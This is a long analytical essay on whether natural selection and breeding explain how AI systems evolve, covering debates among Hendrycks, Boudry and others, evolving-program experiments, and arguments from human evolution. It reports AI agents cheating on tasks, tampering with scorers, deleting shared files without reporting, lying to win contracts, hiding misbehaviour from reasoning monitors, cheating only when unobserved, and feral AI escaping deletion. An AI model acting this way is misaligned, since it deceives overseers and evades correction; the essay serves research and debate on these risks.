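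Boudry thinks AI development resembles the normal history of farming. Thousands of people bred dogs and crops without a central plan, and because they wanted different things, they produced many varieties. He accepts that some breeders of AI will have bad aims, but compares the results to cigarettes, whose makers designed them to be addictive. That fairly describes where the harm comes from, but the average breeder is not a good guide to the danger, since one reckless group could release something that affects everyone.

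They also disagree about how close today's research comes to an ecosystem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model rewrites the code of AI agents and keeps promising versions as parents for the next round. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards open evolution. Boudry considers it still a breeding programme, because the agents succeed by doing well on coding tests that people chose.

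### If some AI escaped

All participants agree that feral AI would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich say that if AI systems competed for survival over many generations without human supervision, they would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, either by accident or because someone releases it on purpose.

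An escaped AI could then be very hard to get rid of, because anything short of complete eradication selects for the copies best able to survive. Suppose there are a million copies, and 100 of them can hide from the programs used to delete them. Each sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. After three sweeps, about one ordinary copy and a dozen hidden ones remain. If these survivors multiply again, over 90% of the new population will be able to hide. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. Müller and colleagues conclude that human control of AI reproduction has to be centralised and, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research puts it, "absolute and complete".

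Boudry accepts the point about resistance but expects a long arms race with no final defeat. He argues that defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without a catastrophe, that well-behaved AI could help hunt down feral AI, and that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But the record of computer viruses is weak evidence about how defenders would fare against an opponent that could improve itself. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that most computer viruses don't evolve, because they have no source of variation. Some do alter their own code to avoid detection, but people usually write the important improvements.

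A reader of Boudry's essay made a more hopeful comparison, to feral dogs. They may be more aggressive than pets, but they are much less hostile to people than wolves are, because people bred their ancestors. An escaped AI might likewise keep much of its trained obedience at first. How long that lasted would depend on how quickly it produced new generations, and software can copy itself far faster than dogs can breed.

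The exchange continued in PNAS that summer. In his letter *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but called the biologists' view of how close it is "overstated". In July Müller and colleagues replied that several AI systems had already copied themselves in experiments without anyone telling them to. They accepted that this copying was not yet a product of evolution, but said it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They also appealed to the precautionary principle.

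Their other main point was that breeders of complex AI have to judge it by its "phenotype", the way it behaves, because they can't read its intentions from its code. Tests of behaviour easily miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing it. If a million customers each used that model once a day, there would be about ten disasters daily. This is the same as the Lenape problem, except that an AI might also recognise that it is being tested.

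Some of the dispute was a misunderstanding. In their April paper, Müller and colleagues had warned of a coming "Wuhan moment", and Boudry objected that the coronavirus had a very long history of evolution in wild animals, while AI has none. Müller and colleagues agreed about the virus, but they had meant that scientists knew before the pandemic how such diseases reach people, and that stricter rules could have made the pandemic less likely. In a letter a week later, Rana and Singh proposed that regulators ask about each system, "Can this system become a lineage?", a question that doesn't depend on whether evolution is already under way.

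### Could selection favour helpful AI?

Selection outside human control need not favour selfishness. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI systems still depend on people for repairs. Copies of the same AI share software and computers, so one fault can stop them all. If people first restore the copies that have helped them, being helpful improves a copy's chances of recovering from such a fault.

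A simplified version shows the effect. In nine years out of ten, each self-serving copy turns into two, while helpful copies spend their resources on people and only maintain their numbers. In the tenth year a fault stops every copy, and people restore only the helpful ones. A lineage with no helpful copies doubles nine times and then dies out. A lineage that is always entirely helpful survives but never grows. If one copy in five is helpful each year, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.8 in each good year and shrinks to a fifth in the bad one:

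1.8^9 × 0.2 ≈ 40

The mixed lineage grows to about 40 times its original size, and no other mixture grows more. This result holds even if the AI doesn't care about people or understand why helping them benefits its lineage.

The advantage disappears if the AI learns to repair itself. If half of the self-serving copies can now recover without help, the lineage with no helpful copies grows 256-fold over the ten years, and the mixed one only about 119-fold. Helpfulness also stops being an advantage if people can't tell which copies helped them. Lo and Zhao add that telling copies apart takes effort but benefits everyone, so people may leave the work to others. Even if selection keeps some of the AI helpful, that may not be enough for people to survive.

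The model supports Hendrycks's view that exchanging favours stops working once AI no longer needs people. It also shows that the outcome depends on particular facts, such as who repairs the computers, some of which people can influence. It is uncertain whether real AI systems will behave as the model predicts, because Lo and Zhao chose its assumptions rather than estimating them from data.

### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

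Part of this debate is about what "natural selection" means. Hendrycks includes selection by people, while Boudry and Friederich usually reserve the term for blind selection, though they call the choice of label a "merely verbal dispute". Either usage is fine if a writer sticks to it, and the same is true of "selfish". Müller and colleagues suggest that cannabis plants may have been controlling the people who bred them for stronger effects. Boudry finds this description misleading, because the breeders' wishes already explain the result. Under either description, if chatbots spread because they are addictive, we should expect them to become more addictive.

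Whether hobbyists who alter a published model count as breeders or as part of an ecosystem also depends partly on how those terms are defined. The factual questions are what the hobbyists select for and whether they could stop the model from spreading.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same vocabulary. Hendrycks expects competition to reward deceptive and power-seeking AI, while Boudry expects customers and regulators to punish it. Müller and colleagues doubt that testers can detect dangerous traits, and they think AI could soon reproduce without people. Boudry thinks defenders could contain AI that did. These are all empirical claims that evidence could change. The two sides are closer on policy than their arguments suggest, since Boudry also thinks governments should probably ban AI agents that replicate in the wild.

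### Are developers breeding out bad conduct?

Boudry says that when a model deceives people, its developers retrain it and select against deception in later releases. If so, deception lowers an AI's fitness. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published figures that allow a partial test of this claim. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. Cheating also included tampering with the program that scored the work.

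| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The lowest rates suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating. OpenAI has the lowest rate of all, even though its agents had broken into Hugging Face only months earlier. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most successful companies in the industry, so a company evidently doesn't need cheating models to compete. This counts against a simple version of Hendrycks's argument.

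The highest rates count against a simple version of Boudry's argument. Developers released models that cheated in more than half of their runs, so the pressure against cheating is either weak or very uneven. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that several of the worst models had published weights, which developers can't recall. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, an agent would cheat 8,000 times in a million similar tasks.

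The figures compare different models at one moment, but breeding produces change over generations. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. This could be because Google is breeding the habit out, or because Flash models are its smaller and cheaper ones. The tracker also does not show whether customers abandon models that cheat. In Lewontin's terms, it shows plenty of variation but not which variants will spread.

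A low score could also mean that a model cheats only when nobody is looking. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, treats its figures on cheating as lower limits because the AI used to spot cheating may miss some cases. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

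Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are honest, 880 cheat openly and 20 cheat only when they don't recognise a test. Rejecting every model that testers catch leaves 120. Cheats fall from 90% of the candidates to 17%, a great improvement, but the share of hidden cheats rises from 2% to 17%. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove a related result for systems that search for their own improvements. If the measure of success is wrong, searching harder only brings the system to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving.

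Something like this happened in a training experiment that Baker and colleagues reported in 2025, which Lo and Zhao cite. Researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models went on misbehaving but stopped writing about it. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes it harder for a model to learn the answers in advance. To find out whether developers are selecting against all cheating or only the cheating they can see, testers would have to follow each company's models over several releases and also check how they behave in real work.

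## Experiments with evolving programs

Hendrycks and his critics argued mainly from the examples of dogs, cuckoos, aircraft and companies. Researchers can also test the argument more directly by giving programs the conditions for natural selection and watching what evolves.

### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) introduced Tierra, a simulated computer full of small programs that copy themselves. Ray, a biologist, wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions and could only copy itself. The simulator flipped bits at random, so some copies differed from their parents. When the memory was about 80% full, the simulator began deleting programs, usually the oldest and those that made the most errors. Ray gave the programs no goal, so those that copied themselves well became more common.

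Parasites soon appeared. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray explains how a single flipped bit could produce one. The original program measured its own length by finding the marker at its end. The mutation turned a marker in the middle into a duplicate of the end marker, so the program stopped measuring there and produced offspring with only 45 instructions. These offspring lacked the code for copying themselves, but they could use their neighbours' because Tierra let programs run each other's code. Later, resistant hosts evolved, then parasites that overcame the resistance, and then programs that hijacked the parasites and drove them extinct.

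Exploitation therefore evolved in software that had no motives, without anyone asking for it. That is better evidence about AI than the behaviour of cuckoos, but Ray had worked hard to make evolution possible. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, so he designed a language of 32 instructions that could tolerate mutations. The brittleness of ordinary code is a good reason to doubt that it will evolve by itself. It is a weaker reason to doubt that language models will, because people can change a model's behaviour by rewording its instructions.

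### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) used system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task, as genes. Each run had 20 agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

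Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it. To create the new agent, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite its prompt "with variation". Prompts therefore varied, new ones resembled old ones, and profitable ones had more descendants, which meets Lewontin's three conditions. The agents had no memory and never learned the rules of the market or whether their answers were right, so they couldn't plan to survive.

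The researchers ran two markets and a neutral condition ten times each. The table gives averages for the first and last rounds. A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word.

| Condition | Rule | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Each wrong answer brings a fine of 500 units | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token | Each token the agent writes costs 1 unit | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
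| Neutral | No money, and two random agents replaced each round | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

To break even, an agent in the accuracy market had to be right 80% of the time, while one in the token market had to use no more than 100 tokens. The prompts changed accordingly. One from the accuracy market began "You are a rigorous mathematics assistant", while one from the token market began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the agents left at the end descended from the same one of the original 20. The prompts were far less brittle than machine code. The runs produced 1,751 prompts, and every agent submitted an answer in every round.

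### What the neutral condition adds

In the neutral condition, the researchers removed agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents, so no prompt had an advantage. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, so it may have been chance. It may also have come from mutation bias, a tendency of the model to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them.

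If the drift is real, it changes which market seems to have had the larger effect. Compared with the first round, accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the accuracy market and fell by 27 in the token market. Compared with the neutral condition in the last round, accuracy was 27 points higher in the accuracy market and 57 points lower in the token market. Rewriting alone may have produced about half of the improvement in the accuracy market, while selection in the token market had to overcome the upward drift. This comparison is rough because accuracy can't rise above 100%, but both markets differed significantly from the neutral condition.

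### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though the market did not reward wrong answers. Accuracy and token use are correlated traits, meaning that they share a cause, so selection on one also changes the other. Dairy cows, for example, became less fertile as farmers bred them for milk yield over many decades. In the experiment, the shared cause was writing out the working, which makes a language model more likely to get arithmetic right but uses tokens. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all the agents and almost as strong in the neutral condition, so the markets didn't create it.

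This result complicates Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding, because breeders can miss a correlated trait, as they missed the poison in the Lenape potato. Pilgrim and colleagues say agents that use fewer tokens but give useless answers resemble the selfish AI that Hendrycks describes, though no agent was pursuing its own interests.

But the only harm was wrong arithmetic, and people set all the rules. A customer who checked the answers could have prevented the collapse by refusing to pay for wrong ones. The researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy and token use are correlated. The experiment therefore shows that selection can change a trait nobody is paying for, but not that the traits real markets reward are correlated with dangerous ones, such as deceptiveness. It also used only one model, with settings the researchers had adjusted in a pilot.

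### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied deception in a simulated contest for contracts. Two agents bid for each job, each with a private profile of its true costs and abilities. In one scenario, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One developer needs 21 days, and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both requirements. The model GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, who compares their statements with the profiles.

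After bidding, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once. The researchers tested six models in 50 scenarios. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the models won 2% to 10% of contracts before rewriting and 20% to 48% afterwards. All six also lied more often. GPT-5, for example, went from making false claims in 64% of its turns to 78%.

The study provides little evidence about how deception begins, because each model was already telling at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before any rewriting. Lying was also unusually safe, because the contest ended when the client chose a winner. No agent had to deliver the website, and none lost customers for failing to deliver it.

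In a smaller test, the researchers advised agents to compete honestly. Gemini then won every contract. It made false claims in about 40% of its turns, compared with 82% when it rewrote its instructions without advice. But honest strategies carried over less well to new scenarios, where Qwen won 67% of contracts with an honest strategy and all of them with a deceptive one.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means a strategy that rare alternatives can't displace once nearly everyone in a population uses it. Testing this requires a population under selection, but in the bidding contest losers did not disappear and winners left no copies. Each agent changed its own behaviour after seeing the result, which is learning. A salesman can likewise learn to exaggerate without any selection taking place. Exaggeration would be under selection if companies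 fired their honest salesmen and trained recruits to imitate the best sellers.

Pilgrim and colleagues make the same distinction between their experiment and this one. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes training a single model, which is more like an animal's development, from selection among whole models and their descendants.

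The distinction affects what people can do about bad behaviour. An agent that learns can follow advice, and advice to be honest did reduce Gemini's lying. In the token market, adding "accuracy matters most" to every prompt would probably have helped only for a while. Rewriting would eventually have produced prompts without that sentence, and those prompts would have spread if they were cheaper to run.

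### When AI systems design their successors

Selection and deliberate redesign could also work together. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which AI systems design their own successors. Genes mutate at random and can mutate back, but an AI might design a successor that has little in common with itself. Harris therefore represents evolution as a tree that branches in only one direction. Each point on the tree is a possible program, and each branch is assigned the probability that the parent designs that successor.

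A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people allot to its descendants. The amount of a program in the next generation is then:

amount of parent × fitness of parent × probability that the parent designs it

People control the fitness and the machines control the designs, so this is a version of the biologists' breeder scenario.

Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, since programs might keep designing worse successors. The long-run outcome depends on how well each program's whole line of descendants does. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. After four generations, A's line has grown threefold and B's eightfold.

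Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which from then on only copies itself. The locked copies preserve good designs that might otherwise disappear.

Harris then divides fitness into a part that comes from real capability and a part that comes from deceiving human evaluators. If the two parts add together and evolve independently, both approach their maximum. For example, suppose two programs each earn 10 units of fitness for capability, and one earns 3 more by misleading evaluators. Its lineage grows 1.3 times as fast, so if the two lineages start at the same size, the deceptive one makes up 93% of the total after ten generations.

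The theorem assumes that deception is advantageous, and Hendrycks and Boudry disagree about whether it is. If evaluators gave nothing to a program they caught lying, the deceptive program in this example would do better only if they caught it less than about 23% of the time. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and how the systems might respond to what people do. It does give a mathematical form to the worry that AI systems could fool their breeders.

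Harris suggests using automatic tests to decide how much computing power each program gets. Because people wouldn't make the decision, a program would gain nothing by deceiving them. Harris acknowledges that it could still gain by cheating on the tests.

### Imitation and reproduction

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how an automatic test can help cheating spread. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid set programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. Vaid instructed agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Agents cheated by writing code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

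Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, in which an automatic check labelled any code that passed the tests as accepted. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents could also start cheating without an example. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record and were not told this.

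Rejecting cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

None of these agents reproduced. Vaid didn't remove honest agents or copy dishonest ones, and the models' weights stayed the same. Cheating spread by imitation, which can be much faster than reproduction. A variant that leaves 30% more offspring than its rivals needs about 26 generations to grow from 1% of a population to 90%, whereas seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's rate of cheating from 9% to 86%.

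Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and in each network one planted agent always cheated. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

But imitated behaviour can also disappear quickly. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of the time for agents who hadn't. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes (39% against 32%). Clearing the conversation would not, however, remove a trait written into a prompt that each new agent inherits.

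Imitation can also work like natural selection if people copy whatever succeeds. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose an AI assistant and told it to act either selfishly or for the common good. Users tended to copy the choices of others whose assistants earned more.

In one of the games, each assistant could keep a unit of money or put it into a common pot, which the game doubled and shared equally among all players. Each player ended up with 2 units if everyone contributed and 1 if nobody did. Whatever the others did, keeping its money gained an assistant half a unit in a group of 4 and almost a whole unit in a group of 64. In larger groups, selfish assistants came to dominate and people ended up worse off. The assistants had no offspring, but users' choices varied, passed from one user to another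 and spread according to how much money they earned, which is enough for selection. In Vaid's experiments, many agents copied even rejected cheats, so success only partly explained why cheating spread.

### From analogy to mechanism

Pilgrim and colleagues have shown that selection can change language-model agents in ways that nobody rewarded. Biology therefore has some bearing on AI wherever people replace unprofitable agents with altered copies of profitable ones. A company that tries many prompts and keeps the cheapest already does something similar.

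The experiments provide much less support for Hendrycks's conclusion that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Tierra's programs evolved without anyone scoring them, but they were tiny and could do nothing outside their simulated computer. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a richer simulated world, still designed by researchers, in which language-model agents have to survive, communicate and reproduce. Pilgrim and colleagues studied selection but not deception. Ying and colleagues did study deception, though without selection, and Harris assumed that deception is advantageous.

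A more direct test would combine the bidding contest with the arithmetic market. Researchers could replace losing bidders with altered copies of the winners, have the client check some of the bidders' claims, and measure how much checking it takes for honest bidders to become more common. Hendrycks would presumably expect it to take more checking than real customers and regulators will do, and Boudry would expect it to take less.

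## Do humans show that training goals fail to carry over?

The experiments with evolving agents involved whole populations, but developers shape a model's behaviour mainly by training it. Some people who fear a catastrophe compare that training to natural selection. Selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people use contraception. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up wanting something else. People made this comparison long before anyone could test what a trained model was pursuing, but researchers now have some direct evidence about that.

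### The argument from inclusive fitness

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods, it will kill everyone. Part of their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who had the highest inclusive fitness.
2. Most people today don't aim at inclusive fitness. They want good food, sex, friendship, status and perhaps a child or two.
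3. Developers make AI with a process that also favours whatever scores well on some measure. This process, gradient descent, repeatedly nudges each of a model's weights in the direction that improves its score.
4. So AI will probably not aim at what its developers trained it for.

The things people want are proxies for reproduction, in that pursuing them usually led to descendants in the conditions our ancestors lived in. Animals have proxies too. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which used to be the sea but is now sometimes the lights of a hotel. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares predicts that AI systems will similarly care about "a bunch of correlates of the training signal", and gives ice cream as a human example. Selection favoured a taste for nourishing food, but people ended up preferring ice cream frozen,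 although it is just as nourishing melted. Bostrom and Sandberg call this "value discordance".

On the strong reading, the argument is that people diverged from what selection favoured, so AI will diverge from what developers train it for. Yudkowsky and Soares hold something close to this view. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes them as calling the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". On the weak reading, the human case shows only that such a divergence is possible, so developers should check for it.

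One example is enough to support the weak reading, because it shows that a process can select for something without producing a creature that wants it. The strong reading also requires that whatever caused this in humans is at work in AI training, and most of the dispute is about whether it is.

### Are people a failure by evolution's measure?

Some critics deny that people diverged very far from what evolution selected for. There are more than eight billion of us, and together we weigh well over ten times as much as all wild land mammals. Most people want children. If our ancestors had cared only about having children, they might never have developed the farming and medicine that allowed the population to grow so large.

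Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection in *A lot of people want kids*, a page in their book's online supplement. Births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023. Sperm banks have to pay donors, though a man who cared mainly about spreading his genes would pay to donate. Most tyrants never used their power to have thousands of children. On this view, the population grew large while the proxies still promoted genetic fitness, and technology is now breaking that link.

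They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, making the child immune to disease. They expect most parents would eventually be delighted with it, which would show that people value children and not DNA. But natural selection favours heritable traits, whatever material carries them. Ten spare copies of its genome don't make a cell fitter. If the new machinery passed on the parents' traits as DNA does, their line would have lost nothing that selection favours. The example works only if the treatment also stops those traits from passing to grandchildren.

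Natural selection is also still acting on humans. Suppose that one person in ten inherits a strong wish for a large family and has twice as many children as everyone else, and that all children take after their parents. After five generations, people with this wish would make up 78% of the population. Low birth rates could therefore be temporary. Similarly, developers can retrain an AI whose goals have diverged from the intended ones, but only while they still control it.

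Whether people count as a success matters less than it seems. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI with some concern for people would be dangerous if it cared about kindness only as much as people care about genetic fitness. It might invent something that is to kindness what contraception is to reproduction, and nobody would recognise it as kind. That possibility is alarming, but the human case doesn't show how likely it is.

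### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Soares gave the name "sharp left turn" to the forecast that at some point an AI's abilities will improve suddenly across many subjects at once, and the methods that had kept it aligned will stop working.

In roughly the last 10,000 years, people went from the first farms to the Moon, although their brains had hardly changed. Abilities that evolved for hunting and living in groups also worked for physics, but the link between people's desires and their genetic fitness carried over far less well. Defenders of the forecast argue that this is because people discover false beliefs when they fail in practice, as when a bridge built on bad physics falls down. Goals aren't corrected in the same way, they argue, because good physics is useful for almost any goal. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, the pessimist adds that human evolution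 is our only example of one optimisation process producing a general intelligence inside another.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities jumped because culture got around a limit of evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. It passes on only its genes, which selection changes very slowly. Culture let human children learn what earlier generations had discovered.

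Pope roughly estimates the size of the effect. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes over 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, culture accumulates information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Once people could pass on their learning, progress was bound to speed up enormously, even if individual brains had improved only gradually.

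To recreate this, AI developers would have to deliberately build a learning process inside the training process, give it about a billion times as much optimisation power as the outer process, let it run unsupervised and then delete nearly everything it learned. Instead, they put most of their computing power into training one large model directly. Pope doubted that all of OpenAI's trial runs for GPT-4 together used as much computing power as the final training run. If so, AI training has no comparable amount of wasted learning that a sudden change could put to use.

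Pope still thinks that AI could improve very quickly, by doing AI research or by producing its own training data. But these would be different causes, and researchers can study them in existing systems. Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected no disastrous conflict in any of the 88 pairs. He suggested testing randomly chosen pairs. He was more worried about models that repeatedly refine their own training data, because a model's values depend more on its data than on its design.

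Critics of this account point out that other animals also pass on what they learn. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their elders, and many songbirds learn local dialects. If other animals could already pass learning between generations, the bottleneck can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps culture became a new kind of search, through which people discovered fire, language and trade one after another. Pope's conclusion depends on knowing why people advanced so fast, and these critics think nobody knows why.

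They have a point, but uncertainty about why human abilities jumped also weakens the forecast, because without knowing the cause we can't say whether it applies to AI. Today's models do lose most of what they learn in a conversation when it ends, which looks a little like Pope's bottleneck. Developers can measure how much the models would gain from keeping it, but we can't infer that from human history.

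### What evolution could and couldn't shape

Pope makes a similar objection to the argument from inclusive fitness. Each modern child learns from scratch in a world that already contains ice cream, rather than growing up on the savannah and then moving to a city that sells it. In engineering terms, our ancestors and modern people are separate training runs on different data. It would be more worrying if a system learned one thing in training and then behaved differently after release, but Pope thinks the human case is not an example of that.

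Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, emphasise that natural selection can act only on the genome. The human genome would fit into less than a gigabyte, while a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, most of which depend on experience. Evolution is therefore more like adjusting the program that trains a network than like gradient descent, which adjusts the network itself. They think gradient descent is closer to the way people learn during their lives. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

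Another difference is that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could hardly have given them the goal of maximising it. The biologist William Hamilton worked out the idea only in 1964. A language model can explain inclusive fitness, or what its developers mean by "helpful", before anyone begins to reward it for being helpful. The model may still not adopt helpfulness as a goal, but training can at least build on a concept the model already has.

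The strength of these objections depends partly on how much of the mind is specified by genes. When CuriousApe11 asked about the comparison in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that evolution mostly designs a learning process, which then forms most of the mind during a person's life. But he noted that the psychologist Steven Pinker, among others, thinks learning matters less, and he placed Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to Pinker. If genes determine much of what people want, evolution is more like AI training than Pope allows.

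Defenders of the weak reading can accept most of this. They only need the claim that different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, and machine learning provides its own examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right. Gradient descent could adjust every weight in the agent, but the agent still learned the wrong goal because nothing in its training distinguished "get the coin" from "go right".

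### Selective breeding as a model of training

Selective breeding may be a better comparison for AI training than natural selection or childhood. Developers choose the texts, tasks and rewards, much as breeders choose which animals reproduce. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that people carefully bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably turn out that way, at least within the present range of human ability. He thought the method might eventually fail, but only far beyond that range.

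On this view, contraception is irrelevant. Nobody thinks a Labrador has gone wrong because it doesn't try to have as many puppies as possible. Its breeders wanted a dog that would bring back a dead duck without chewing it, and by that standard they did well. An AI should likewise be judged by whether it does what its developers selected for.

Defenders of the argument from inclusive fitness reply that breeding controls only what the breeder checks. They give the example of tigers, which evolved to be hard for deer to see. Deer can't easily tell orange from green, so tigers could be bright orange, which is conspicuous to anyone who can. Breeders similarly missed the poison in the Lenape potato. AI may also have many more unchecked traits than a dog, because dog breeders start with a familiar animal, while AI developers start with a network that could become almost anything.

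However, gradient descent is much more precise than breeding. It adjusts every weight in response to examples, while a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation or combination of genes. No one could breed a dog to speak English. Neural networks also tend to find simple solutions that fit their training data, so training won't necessarily find a bad solution just because many exist. But the simplest solution isn't always the intended one, as the agent that ran right shows.

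The breeding comparison therefore leads to a narrower worry than the strong reading does. It suggests that developers will mostly get what they reward, but with side effects they didn't look for, and that they will make mistakes about what they are rewarding.

### Why friendly answers don't settle it

Some critics think this debate over which comparison is better is out of date. In 2005 nobody had a general-purpose AI to examine, so evolution was a reasonable place to look for clues. Researchers can now study many trained models, and these critics would base predictions on those models rather than on such comparisons.

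Barnett and colleagues argue that the direct evidence favours optimism, because millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training and rarely if ever catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained models "over and over and over" until they sounded friendly, so sounding friendly is weak evidence of what they want. Barnett and colleagues object that this makes the theory impossible to refute, and that by the same logic a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies might be trying to poison the office.

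A model that cares about its users would give friendly answers, but so would a model that cares only about scoring well with whoever rewards them. Friendly answers therefore can't tell us which kind of model we have. They are, however, evidence against theories that predict today's models would already behave badly most of the time. The comparison with colleagues who bake cookies is also a little unfair, because people have a lifetime of evidence about why colleagues bake, and developers have often caught models pursuing high scores.

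Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of bad AI behaviour have a similar weakness, because both sides can explain them. The examples include blackmail, cheating on programming tasks, extreme flattery and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares regard these as signs of "alien drives", while Barnett and colleagues object that people also blackmail, cheat, flatter and hate. A model with ordinary human vices could still be dangerous if it were powerful enough. A better test would put a model in a situation where the rival accounts of its goal predict different behaviour.

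### Testing what o3 was pursuing

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader (the automated process that scores its work) will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically. The researchers therefore led models to believe that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted.

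The researchers had an AI write thousands of fictional memos, news articles and style guides, and trained the model further on them. In the documents for one copy of the model, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. A second copy was trained on documents with these preferences reversed. If both copies wrote code the way the grader preferred, the model was probably trying to please the grader. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the instructions because a capable model may suspect a trick. One model said it would side with users because that was what graders would reward.

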